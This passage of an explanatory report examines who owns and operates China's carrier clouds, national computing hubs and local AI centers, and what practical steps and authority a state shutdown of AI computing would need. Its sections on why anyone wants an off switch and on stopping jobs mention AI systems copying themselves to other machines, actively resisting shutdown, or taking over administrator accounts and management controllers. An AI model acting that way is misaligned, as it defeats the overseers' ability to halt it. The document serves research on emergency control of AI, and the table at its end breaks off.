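# State-owned carrier clouds and national computing hubs in China: who runs them and whether the state can switch them off

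## The three kinds of state-linked computing, and what switching them off would require

State-linked computing in China, meaning data centers that public bodies own, plan or finance, takes three main forms. The three state-owned telecom operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom (the carriers), sell cloud services and run AI data centers alongside their phone and internet networks. The central government has named eight regions as national computing hubs and steers large data centers toward them. Cities, counties and provinces have also put money into intelligent computing centers (*zhisuan zhongxin*), which are data centers built around AI chips rather than ordinary servers or scientific supercomputers.

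A state shareholding is only part of what a Chinese official would need to switch a machine off. This matters outside China because several recent proposals for handling a dangerous AI system rely on governments halting computing at short notice, and state ownership seems to put Beijing in an unusually good position to do that. From abroad, China's state-linked computing can look like one state-run computer, and some of the people building it describe it in similar terms. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, a project by the provincial government's Peng Cheng Lab and the technology company Huawei aims to link AI centers and supercomputers into a grid that allocates computing like a public utility.

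### Carriers, hubs and local centers

The carriers are companies whose parent groups are owned by SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's shares in state enterprises. They build on a large scale. China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The carriers also own most of the long-distance fiber that other companies' data centers use, so a carrier can have a part in a data center without owning any of its servers.

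A hub, by contrast, is a region designated under East Data, West Computing, a program that moves data processing from the crowded coast toward places with cheaper land and electricity. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from the industry and telecoms ministry (MIIT), lists four hubs around the big population centers and four in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The eight hubs contain ten data-center clusters. Hub status affects where companies build data centers but doesn't determine who owns them. By the middle of 2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

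Local intelligent computing centers usually begin with a city or provincial government that wants its own AI industry. The owner is often a local state company, such as an urban construction investment company that borrows to build infrastructure, and it may hire a technology firm or a carrier to run the machines. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, counts more than 30 cities developing such centers, with technology firms and state-owned enterprises in the lead.

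These categories overlap because one is a type of company, one is a place and one is a type of facility. China Mobile, for example, has a large data center in Hohhot, inside the Inner Mongolia hub. A carrier's data center can also hold a private company's servers, and a city-owned center can be located in a hub and depend on a carrier's staff. Adding up the capacity of the three groups would therefore count some machines twice.

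### What an EFLOPS total measures

Chinese officials measure computing in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) calculations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. Chinese sources often shorten PFLOPS to "P". MIIT's 2023 glossary equates 1 EFLOPS to about 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million laptops. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 1 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so about a thousand of them make 1 EFLOPS.

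China's AI computing capacity is growing very fast. It stood at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, an agency under the state planning commission (cited in CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). By the end of June 2026 it had reached 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year (TechNode, *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030*, 2026). An MIIT official announced the latest figure, 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146%, at a press conference of the State Council Information Office, the cabinet's press office (Zhou and Zhao, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). MIIT's new five-year plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030 as one of its 13 main indicators (Cui, *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发*, 2026). Reaching that target from the September level would take growth of about 37% a year, far less than the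 current pace.

All of these are peak figures, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the fastest rate at which each could calculate. Real jobs run well below the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The peak rate also depends on precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) a chip uses for each number. Chinese AI totals usually assume 16 bits, and the same chip would score lower at 32. MIIT's 2023 plan set a goal for 2025 of 300 EFLOPS of computing of all kinds, with 35% of it, or 105 EFLOPS, for AI, but it did not specify the precision. The official count for the end of 2025 was fifteen times the AI goal. Some of the difference is new machines and some may be a change in how computing was measured, but the two figures alone don't show how much is due to each.

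Installed chips can also sit idle. In 2023 MIIT wanted extra justification for new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use, and raising utilization is still one of its aims for 2030, according to CCTV News' *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told a conference in September 2026 that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether anyone can see what is in them, schedule it and use it.

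A total also doesn't show how the chips are grouped. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast links between them, usually on one site, so chips of different makes in different provinces can't simply be counted as one big machine. TechNode reports that in mid-2026 China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. MIIT plans more of these, some with 100,000 chips or more.

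The difficulty of a shutdown depends more on how computing capacity is divided among sites and operators than on the total. A hundred EFLOPS on one campus under one administrator would be much easier to shut down than the same capacity spread across fifty cities and fifty operators. A shutdown would also have to cover idle machines, because their operators could bring them into use to take over work from the machines that stopped.

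### The layers of a data center

MIIT defines a computing center as a combination of power, cooling and water systems with computing hardware and software. The table divides these parts more finely, from the bottom layer up, to help show who can stop what. The owners and operators it lists are typical possibilities, and any one site may differ.

| Layer | What it includes | Possible owner | Usual operator |
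|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Site, data halls, doors and guards | Local state company, carrier or private developer | Facility operator |
| Power | Grid connection, transformers, batteries, backup generators | Grid company outside the site, building owner inside it | Grid company and facility operator |
| Cooling | Chillers, pumps, liquid loops, water supply | Building owner | Facility operator |
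| Network link | Fiber and routers that connect the site to the outside | Usually a carrier | Carrier |
| Servers and chips | AI chips, processors, storage, internal network | Carrier, cloud company, local state company or leasing firm | Server operator |
| Cloud software | Programs that share out machines and start or stop jobs | Cloud company or carrier | Its administrators, often in another city |
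| Customer's job | A model in training, or one answering users | AI company, university or public agency | The customer |

The table distinguishes the facility operator, which runs the building and its cooling and electrical systems, from the server operator, which holds administrator rights on the machines and can stop what runs on them. Sometimes one company does both. In a rented data hall (colocation), the landlord supplies space, power and cooling, while the tenant brings its own servers and keeps the administrator rights.

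Suppose a carrier owns a building in Inner Mongolia and rents a hall to a private cloud company, which sells computing time to an AI startup in Hangzhou. The startup can end its own job, and the cloud company's administrators can remotely end the job or lock the startup's account. The carrier's technicians can do neither because they have no login, but they can open the hall's breakers, which would stop the startup's job and every other customer's. The carrier's network division could disconnect the site from outside networks while leaving the chips running.

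So stopping the computing through software is precise but needs the cooperation of the company that controls the software, while cutting the building's power needs much less cooperation but does much more collateral damage. Cooling matters too, because densely packed AI servers overheat within minutes without it. It also uses a good deal of the electricity. According to CCPIT figures, for every 100 units of power that reached the computing equipment at China's very large facilities in 2025, another 34 on average went to cooling and other overheads.

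### Why anyone wants an off switch

Calls for a shutdown capability come mostly from researchers who worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining it would require extreme sacrifices or be impossible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and treats them as worth having even for people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary.

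The most detailed of these emergency plans is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University. It sorts responses into three classes of increasing severity. Responses in the first class stay within a single data center. In the second, authorities shut down particular computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cut network links. In the third, they turn off power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic side effects. Gruetzemacher acknowledges a weakness in the second class, which assumes that the AI system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach and control.

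*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt before any emergency. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations in total. That limit is low compared with China's capacity. A center with one EFLOPS of computing power, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach it in about 29 days. The ban would therefore have to apply as strictly to a mid-sized city-owned center as to China Mobile's largest campus.

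The idea has some official basis in China. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Their possible responses to a loss of control include computing providers suspending access to the hardware that a runaway system would need to spread.

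Centralized AI governance may not make state-linked computing easier to switch off in China than elsewhere. A commentary on Lawfare, a US site on law and security, describes Chinese AI governance as a centralized process shaped by state mandates and regulators. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, summarize the usual portrait of the Chinese model as comprehensive and top-down, with little room for anyone else to act. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, describes authority as more centralized than in the United States, but says local governments have a pivotal role in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. All three sources are about rules, and it is an inference that Beijing can switch off machines because it sets the rules centrally. That inference may be fair where a carrier owns and runs the servers, but it needs much more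 support where a city owns the building and a private firm holds the passwords.

### What a working shutdown needs

Shutting down computing in practice requires knowing where the machines are, authority to order a stop, someone on site or at a console who can act, speed, and a way to keep the machines off. If one of these is missing, the others may not help much.

The halt literature treats location in more detail than any other requirement. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They judge that tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers face no technological hurdles, while chips that securely report their own position are still far from ready. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any concentration of more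 than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Divided into groups of 16, China's September 2026 total would make more than 160,000 clusters, though many of the chips are actually in far larger groups. Records also go out of date quickly. If the official growth rate is right, more than half of China's AI computing capacity in September 2026 had not existed a year before. A targeted stop also requires knowing whose servers are in which hall and what is running on them.

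Authority means that a particular body may order a particular company to do something, and that the company must obey. A shareholder can instruct the managers of its own firm, while a regulator can give only the orders its legal powers allow, and a landlord only those the lease allows. Those with authority also need some agreement on when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, an official with undoubted authority may still hesitate for hours, particularly if a shutdown prompted by a false alarm would take hospitals or payment systems offline.

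The order then has to reach a person who can carry it out. In the Inner Mongolia example above, this could be an administrator with the right login or an electrician with access to the breakers. The two may work for different companies in different provinces, and neither is likely to work for the government. To switch data centers off, a ministry needs a way to reach such people at any hour, as well as a complete list of the sites.

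How fast a shutdown must be depends on its purpose. An order to stop building an unlicensed data center can succeed even if it takes a month to carry out, but an hour may be too long for an AI system that is copying itself to other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "shutdown assumption" for the belief that people can simply switch computers off, and breaks it into three conditions: people must identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Gruetzemacher favors automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts that stop a falling stock market, for accidents that unfold faster than officials can decide. He prefers deliberate steps against a system that actively resists, with higher officials approving the harsher ones. Those steps take time, as does the confirmation he wants before anyone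 interferes with the power grid.

Casual discussions of an off switch tend to overlook the need to keep machines off. A customer whose job stops in one data center can restart it in another from a saved copy. An owner under financial pressure can sell the servers, and the buyer can plug them in somewhere else. Gruetzemacher argues that each containment measure should stay in place until authorities have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting containment earlier would put them back where they started. This could take months, during which someone has to guard the hall or hold the chips, and someone has to bear the cost of expensive equipment that earns nothing. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because they doubt that remote checks are reliable enough yet.

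## What the carriers own, lease and operate

State ownership should give the state the most control over a carrier's own AI cluster, where a company with a state-owned parent owns the chips and employs the people with the passwords. In mid-2026 the three carriers reported about 228 EFLOPS of AI computing between them, including machines that China Mobile rents from others. This was roughly a tenth of the national total. Even where a carrier owns everything, control may be split among a cloud subsidiary, a provincial branch and outside contractors.

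### The companies inside each carrier

The carriers are among China's largest cloud providers. China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud ranks second in China for public cloud infrastructure, according to the company's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Each carrier has a state-owned parent group with one or more listed companies below it. Below those, provincial companies and specialist subsidiaries carry out most of the work.

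China Mobile has the simplest ownership chain. Its parent group holds about 68.67% of the listed company, China Mobile Limited, according to China Mobile's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). The listed company fully owns a subsidiary in each of the 31 mainland provinces and regions, and these sell phone, computing and AI services. It also fully owns nearly all of its specialist subsidiaries. The unit responsible for its cloud, Mobile Cloud, is called the Cloud Company.

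China Unicom has a longer chain of ownership. Its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) names the state-owned Unicom Group as the ultimate parent. The next company down is listed in Shanghai and owns most of a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. That holding company is the immediate parent of a company listed in Hong Kong, whose main business is holding investments. The mainland operating company is one level further down. Unicom Cloud is the group's cloud brand.

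China Telecom's parent group and listed company share senior managers. In August 2026 the listed company appointed Li Yunzhuang as an executive vice-president, according to Zhang's article in the newspaper National Business Daily, *中国电信2026年半年报* (2026). Li is also a deputy general manager of the parent group, and earlier helped to run Tianyi Cloud and headed the Hainan and Zhejiang branches. An instruction from the parent may therefore reach a provincial data center faster than the ownership chart suggests, because the managers involved know one another and may have held one another's jobs.

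Local contracts give some idea of who runs the servers day to day. In 2023 the city of Nanyang, in Henan province, bought its government cloud from China Mobile's Henan company rather than from the cloud subsidiary. The contract obliges the Henan company to respond "unconditionally" if regulators' requirements change. In Shanghai, China Telecom's city branch supplies and maintains the servers and storage behind Minhang district's health cloud under a 2026 contract, *闵行区卫健委医卫云IaaS层运维服务*. The same branch charged 47.08 million yuan (about $7 million) to run Xuhui district's government cloud and network under *2025年徐汇区政务云、政务网综合运维服务*. These are ordinary government clouds. A large AI cluster may be more centralized, but someone local still has to look after the building and replace broken parts.

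The Shanghai and Henan operators also differ in legal status. China Telecom's Shanghai branch is part of the company, so headquarters can instruct it as it would any department. China Mobile's Henan company is a subsidiary, a separate legal person with its own managers and contracts, which headquarters directs as its owner. In practice, both probably follow headquarters' instructions. The difference would matter more if a customer sued over an interrupted service, or if local managers wanted a written order before acting.

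The carriers are trying to reduce the fragmentation. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile set up an Office of Computing Power and redefined the Cloud Company's role as it moved to unify planning, centralize scheduling and integrate operations, according to its *2026 Interim Results* (2026). Those aims imply that planning and scheduling had been spread across several units. China Telecom has been working on coordination between its provincial and specialist companies, and China Unicom cut the number of management departments at its headquarters by nearly 40%.

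So the cloud subsidiary probably runs the software platform, and the provincial company probably runs the site and often deals with the customer. If only one of them received a stop order, that company might still need the other's cooperation to carry it out, particularly if the order went beyond ending a single job.

### What outside firms do

Carriers buy their AI servers from other companies, often in very large batches. In June 2026 China Telecom named the winners of a $1.7 billion order for 40,000 servers, according to The Next Web's *China Telecom's $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026). Huawei did not bid, but the largest share of the order went to servers with chips from its ecosystem. Such a server can have one company's chips in another's chassis, and the carrier may need both companies for repairs and software updates.

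Provincial companies also take on building work. China Mobile's Guangdong company won a contract to build a support platform for computing services, according to TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026). The design excludes imported equipment and uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, system architecture, internal links and storage. Because Huawei supplies so many of the parts, the carrier may depend on Huawei's engineers for anything beyond routine administration.

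Tenders from Shenzhen's Longgang district show how much routine work an owner can hand to a supplier. The owner is a local company rather than a carrier, but the equipment is similar. In one tender, for new AI servers, the supplier must design the system, install and cable the machines, do the initial configuration and testing, train the customer's staff, and then provide three years of inspections and troubleshooting. Whoever does the initial configuration normally sets the first administrator passwords, so the owner has full control only after changing them.

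A company in Longgang also sought a contractor to run an AI cluster in Gui'an, about 900 kilometers away in the southwestern province of Guizhou. The tender covers AI servers, ordinary servers, storage, network and security equipment, and the software platform. The contract lasts a year, and the owner can renew it twice. If a carrier used a similar arrangement, the people best placed to stop its servers could be employees of a service firm whose contract might expire in a few months.

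Software also does a growing part of the operating work. Huawei and China Telecom won an industry award for a project that put more than 900 AI agents into the carrier's operations (Huawei, 2026). China Telecom had earlier credited its "digital employees" with making fault handling 30% more efficient. These tools could speed up a shutdown by finding the affected machines and preparing the commands. But they are built to keep services running, so a carrier that relied on them would need to check that its staff could still shut down a cluster without them, or while they were automatically trying to repair it.

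### What each capacity figure counts

All three carriers published figures for the end of June 2026, but they don't all count the same things.

| Carrier | AI computing capacity | What it counts | Reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, own machines | 70.8 EFLOPS | Machines the carrier owns | 94% |
| China Telecom, wider total | Over 118.8 EFLOPS | Own machines plus those of other companies connected to its platform | No separate figure |
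| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS | Self-built plus rented machines | Over 90% of resources in service |
| China Unicom | Over 45 EFLOPS | No breakdown | 74%, for racks rather than chips |

The two China Telecom totals come from the company's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). They differ by 48 EFLOPS, which is the capacity that other companies have connected to Xirang, the carrier's scheduling platform. China Telecom added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own in the half-year, so it started the year with 46. The wider total was then 91 EFLOPS. Nearly all of the increase since then has come from the carrier's own machines, and their share of the wider total has risen from about 51% to 60%.

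China Telecom has also built four clusters of 10,000 AI chips each, using a mix of chip types. If every chip were as fast as an Nvidia H100, which is unlikely, the four clusters would total about 40 EFLOPS. At least 30 EFLOPS of the carrier's own capacity must therefore be in other clusters, so shutting down all of its own capacity would take action at many sites.

China Mobile includes rented capacity in its total computing capacity, according to both its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) and its 2026 interim results. That total grew from 92.5 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 112.7 in June 2026. In mid-2025 China Mobile reported 61.3 EFLOPS, of which it had built 33.3 itself, so 46% was rented. If that proportion still held a year later, about 61 of the 112.7 EFLOPS would be its own.

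China Unicom reported 45 EFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and more than 45 six months later, although it spent over 80% more on computing in that half-year than a year earlier. Some of the new equipment may not have been in service by June, or the company may have been quoting a rounded minimum.

High utilization makes a shutdown more disruptive. If 94% of China Telecom's own machines are busy, a broad shutdown would interrupt many customers, and only about 4 EFLOPS would be free to take over their work. But utilization can also mean the share of machines that customers have booked, including idle ones, in which case the spare capacity would be larger. China Mobile's figure excludes machines not yet in service.

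### The carriers' share of the national total

China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS, China Mobile's 112.7 and China Unicom's 45 add up to 228.5 EFLOPS, or about 10% of the 2,185 that China had at the end of June. Including other companies' machines on China Telecom's platform raises the carriers' total to 276.5 EFLOPS, or about 13%.

The carriers own a smaller share of China's AI computing than either of those figures. If China Mobile still owns the same proportion of its computing as in mid-2025, its own machines supply 61 EFLOPS, and the three carriers together own about 177 EFLOPS, or 8%. If it instead rented everything it added after mid-2025, the three own about 149 EFLOPS, or 7%. A reasonable estimate is that the carriers own between 7% and 10%.

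Their share may also be slipping. The same calculation for the end of 2025, with rented machines included, gives 183.5 out of 1,590 EFLOPS, or 11.5%. Over the following six months, the carriers' capacity grew by about a quarter while the national total grew by 37%, so private cloud companies, local governments and other owners must have added capacity faster.

These percentages are approximate. China Mobile measures its capacity at 16-bit precision, while the other two carriers don't specify a precision for their headline figures. The national statisticians may also count machines differently from the companies that run them. Some machines may be counted twice, since a server that China Mobile rents could belong to another carrier, or to a city-owned center connected to China Telecom's platform. The carriers reported all their totals themselves, and checking them would require an independent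 estimate of who owns China's AI chips.

The carriers are much bigger in data centers than in AI chips. China Telecom has nearly 8 gigawatts of data-center power capacity, including 16 campuses in the 100-megawatt class. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, or a little over 1 kilowatt per PFLOPS. Even at 5 kilowatts per PFLOPS, a generous allowance for less efficient chips and for cooling, China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS would need only about 350 megawatts, less than 5% of that capacity. The rest serves ordinary servers and customers' machines in rented data halls, or is still unused. China Mobile also earns more from data centers than from AI computing services, with 19 billion yuan from the former and 5.3 billion from the latter in the first half of 2026.

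### Stopping a job in a carrier's own cluster

If China Telecom received a valid order to stop one customer's training run in a 10,000-chip cluster that it owns and operates, its staff could take the steps listed in the table. The table also shows who usually holds each control in a large cluster, though individual sites may differ.

| Step | Who usually holds the control | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
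| Find the customer and the job | Cloud operations staff, with help from billing | Everything |
| Freeze the queue | Cluster administrators | Jobs that have already started |
| Cancel the job | Cluster administrators | Other customers' jobs |
| Revoke the customer's accounts | Cloud account administrators | Programs already running under those accounts |
| Power off the servers remotely | Server administrators, sometimes a contractor | Management controllers, storage, network and cooling |
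| Open the breakers | The facility operator's electricians | Other halls and sites |

A carrier can find a job most easily when the customer uses the carrier's own scheduling software, which records the account behind each job and the servers it uses. The billing system then connects the account to a company. But some customers rent whole servers and install their own software. The carrier can see which machines they have and how much power the machines use, but it may not know whether they are training a model or running one to answer users. The customer on the bill may also be a reseller, and the carrier would then have to ask the reseller who is using the chips.

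Freezing the queue prevents waiting jobs from starting. Slurm, a scheduler that many computing clusters use, can do this while letting current jobs continue. If someone switched off a few servers without first freezing the queue, the same job might reappear on others, because large clusters often restart failed jobs automatically. Chips break down regularly during long training runs, so engineers set up the software to treat a dead server as a fault and resume the job from its latest saved copy on a spare server.

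The administrators can then cancel the job, which normally takes seconds or minutes. This is the least disruptive way to comply with a narrow order. It frees the chips but leaves the saved copies of the model in storage, so someone also has to lock the storage to keep the customer from restarting the job elsewhere.

Revoking the customer's accounts blocks new logins and commands, but it usually doesn't affect programs that are already running, because the customer's permissions were checked when those programs started. A model that answers users over the internet could therefore stay online after its owner had lost access to the account. Administrators need to cancel the job as well as lock the account, and to look for other accounts and access keys the customer uses.

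If the software stops responding or administrators no longer trust it, they can power off the servers through their management controllers. A management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board that stays on while the server is off. It can force a shutdown whatever the main operating system is doing, and a script can send the command to thousands of servers at once. Larger sites often connect the controllers through a separate network. The Longgang server tender, for instance, lists separate switches for the controllers, for customer traffic and for the links between AI chips.

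A forced shutdown gives programs no time to save their work and can damage files. It also leaves the controllers on, so anyone with access to them can start the servers again. An intruder or AI system that had taken over the administrators' accounts might have reached the controllers too. A carrier preparing for that would keep separate passwords for the controllers and a way to reach them that doesn't depend on its normal login system.

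As a last resort, an electrician can switch off a rack, a row or a whole hall by opening the right breakers in the building. Cutting the grid supply only shifts the load to batteries and then to generators, so a quick stop requires opening the breakers between the batteries and the servers. This also turns off the management controllers, so nobody can restart the servers remotely until someone restores the power.

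The carriers have published little about how long it would take to stop a customer's job. Once the right staff are at their consoles, the software steps should take minutes. Confirming the order, identifying the customer and deciding who will take responsibility for interrupting paid work will probably take longer. If copies of the job are running in several provinces, staff may have to repeat the process at each site or hand it to a central team with access to all of them.

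### Accessed and rented machines

China Telecom's scheduling platform, Xirang, can display another company's cluster much like one of the carrier's own. China Telecom says that Xirang works with more than 20 types of chip and aims to make computing power visible, available and controllable throughout the network. Zhang describes the whole 118.8 EFLOPS as under the platform's management, but for the 48 EFLOPS that belong to others, management may involve little more than an agreement to exchange information and accept jobs.

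A carrier has less control over a cluster it accesses through Xirang than over its own, because its commands go to software that the owner controls. In its own cluster, a cancellation goes to a scheduler that the carrier's staff administer, and if the scheduler fails, they can use the management controllers and breakers. In an accessed cluster, the carrier can ask the owner's software to cancel jobs that came through Xirang, and the software may cancel them automatically, but the only step the carrier can take alone is to stop sending new jobs. It cannot end jobs run by the owner or its direct customers, and it has neither the passwords for the management controllers nor a key to the electrical room.

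Disconnecting another owner's cluster from Xirang could make it harder to supervise. The chips would stay on and the owner could use the freed capacity for other work, but the carrier would no longer see how heavily the chips were used. The state would have to direct any order to stop those machines to the owner or the site's operator.

China Mobile's control over the capacity it rents depends on the terms of the lease. If the lease gives the carrier whole servers with full administrator rights, its staff can cancel jobs and force a shutdown as they would on their own equipment. If it buys computing time as a service, the supplier keeps those rights and the carrier can stop only its own use and that of its customers. Either way, the owner gets the machines back when the lease ends. China Mobile could obey a stop order and hand back the servers, but it would have no say in whether the owner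 then rented them to someone else.

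## Who is inside the national computing hubs

The carriers own at most about a tenth of China's AI computing, so a broad shutdown would mostly involve other companies' machines. By official count, about four-fifths of the national total is in the eight national computing hubs. State carriers, private cloud companies, chip makers and commercial landlords all have data centers there, and several may have equipment or staff in the same building.

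### What hub status does

Hub status is a planning designation. The state planning commission (NDRC) and three other central bodies approved the hubs in eight letters dated 20 December 2021 and 7 February 2022, according to *发行可转换公司债券购买资产并募集配套资金报告书* (2026), a filing by Range Intelligent, a data-center company listed in Shenzhen. *China approves ten data center clusters* (Dunn, 2022) lists the other three as MIIT, the internet regulator (CAC) and the National Energy Administration. *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity* (Wang, 2022) dates the approval of the whole project to 17 February 2022.

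The letters allowed each region to start building a hub but did not make the central government the operator of any data center. Some of the largest sites were already there. China Telecom was building its Guizhou campus in 2013. By 2020 it had chosen Guizhou and Inner Mongolia for its two national bases for backup and offline analysis, according to Tianyi Cloud's *东数西算加快云网与数据融合* (2022).

In the Gansu hub, the city of Qingyang offers companies industrial land at 200,000 yuan per mu (about $440,000 a hectare) and electricity at no more than 0.4 yuan (6 cents) per kilowatt-hour (Xinhua, *AI token boom gives new value to northwest China's computing hub*, 2026). The hubs also get better network links. By the end of 2025 they had 145 long-distance fiber cables, and data took less than 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs or from any province to a hub (China.com.cn, *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026).

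Energy quotas give local governments more direct control over new projects. Shanghai is part of the Yangtze River Delta hub. In a 2022 notice, its economy and information technology commission invited companies to propose data centers. District governments screened the projects first and had to fit the energy use of those they supported within their own energy-saving targets. Each project needed at least 18 megawatts of rack power and had to bring in 200,000 yuan of revenue and 10,000 yuan of tax per kilowatt each year.

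The commission's 2023 list of qualifying projects includes a China Unicom campus and one for GDS, a commercial data-center company. Each has 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts, the minimum. State ownership evidently did not exempt the China Unicom project from the screening. A separate company, Lingang Shuzhi Technology, applied for that project, so the company a campus is named after may not be the one that builds it.

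These controls are strongest before a data center opens. A city can refuse to give a project land or an energy allowance, but once the servers are running, the officials who approved the site can't log in to them and may not know who the customers are. NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said at a June 2026 briefing that market forces would play the decisive role in construction, while the ministries would coordinate and guide.

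Outside pilot areas in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, the state limits foreign investors to half of a data center, as Dai explains in *ASIA: How to Pick Your Hub*. The Chinese partner that holds the rest can be a private company.

### The eight hubs and ten clusters

Each hub has one or two designated data-center clusters, smaller areas where the government wants large sites to concentrate. The table combines the official layout with the roles and local advantages that CCTV News described in October 2026.

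| Hub | Data-center clusters | Role or local advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serves the capital, with a one-way delay of no more than 2 milliseconds |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu; a development zone where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet | Serves eastern industry; Wuhu offers several types of computing for sale |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and returns the results |
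| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Sends some model training to Xinjiang, 2,000 kilometers away |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Wind and solar power |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower, a mild climate and an early start |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Large AI models on Chinese chips |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Dry, cool air for cooling servers |

In June 2026 the NDRC described the layout as "8+10+3", meaning eight hubs, ten clusters and three regions where planners want to develop computing and electricity supply together. All of these are places rather than operators.

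A list of hubs would also leave out some of the sites to shut down. When a company in the Chongqing hub sends its data to Xinjiang for training, it uses chips outside all eight hubs, so an order that covered only the Chongqing cluster would miss them.

### How much computing the hubs contain

Officials put the hubs' share of China's AI computing at about 80%, and slightly higher in some statements. In August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration gave a figure of roughly 620 of 780 EFLOPS, or 79%, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Racks, which hold ordinary servers as well as AI chips, are a little less concentrated. The provinces that contain hubs had about 72.6% of China's 10.85 million standard racks in mid-2025, according to China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) figures cited by Dai.

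The hubs can have a high share of the computing even if most of it hasn't moved west. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene and Nick argue that most of it has gone to cheaper land around rich eastern cities. Beijing's data centers, for example, have spread into Hebei, and Shanghai's into Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. They cite CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces, in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Gansu and Ningxia are not in the top ten.

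Both claims can be true because four of the eight hubs surround large cities. Eight of the top ten provinces in the ranking are in hub regions, and six of those eight are in the east. The 80% figure is the share of computing inside the hubs' boundaries. The ranking shows which provinces have the most computing but not how much each has, so it can't establish that most of the capacity is in the east.

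Local figures give a rough idea of how much computing the hubs have. Guizhou had more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025, over 90% of it for AI, according to CGTN. *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (Lian, 2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had 125 EFLOPS by June 2026, 96% of it for AI. Xinhua gives 142 EFLOPS for Qingyang's industrial park in April. Together these three places had about 400 EFLOPS of AI computing, roughly a fifth of the 1,882 EFLOPS China had at the end of March.

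That sum leaves out Ningxia and the rest of Inner Mongolia, so the four remote hubs together must have more than a fifth. But if all eight hubs have 80%, the four around the big cities probably have most of it, which supports ChinaTalk's description of where the machines are.

New construction may be changing the balance. Hohhot aims to reach 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, more than three times its June total. Morgan Stanley expects data centers in remote regions to account for about 70% of new orders, with 2.4 gigawatts in 2026 and 3.3 in 2027, according to China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026).

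Companies have financial reasons both to move into the hubs and to stay out. The NDRC justified the program by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs. ChinaTalk points out that operating costs exclude chips and construction, and cites an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility over three years. Cheap power therefore saves less than it seems to, particularly if a company struggles to hire engineers at a remote site.

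The shortage of engineers could also affect a shutdown. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5% of China's data-center specialists were in the north, east and south of the country. A western site may therefore rely on a small local crew to run the building and on administrators who log in from an eastern city, so a stop order might have to reach both groups.

### Who runs Wuhu, Qingyang and Horinger

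The mix of companies differs between clusters. The table lists companies with a known presence in three of them, but a company that owns a building may hire another to run it, and the contracts for most sites aren't published.

| Cluster | Building owners or investors | Likely facility operators | Known or likely server operators |
|---|---|---|---|
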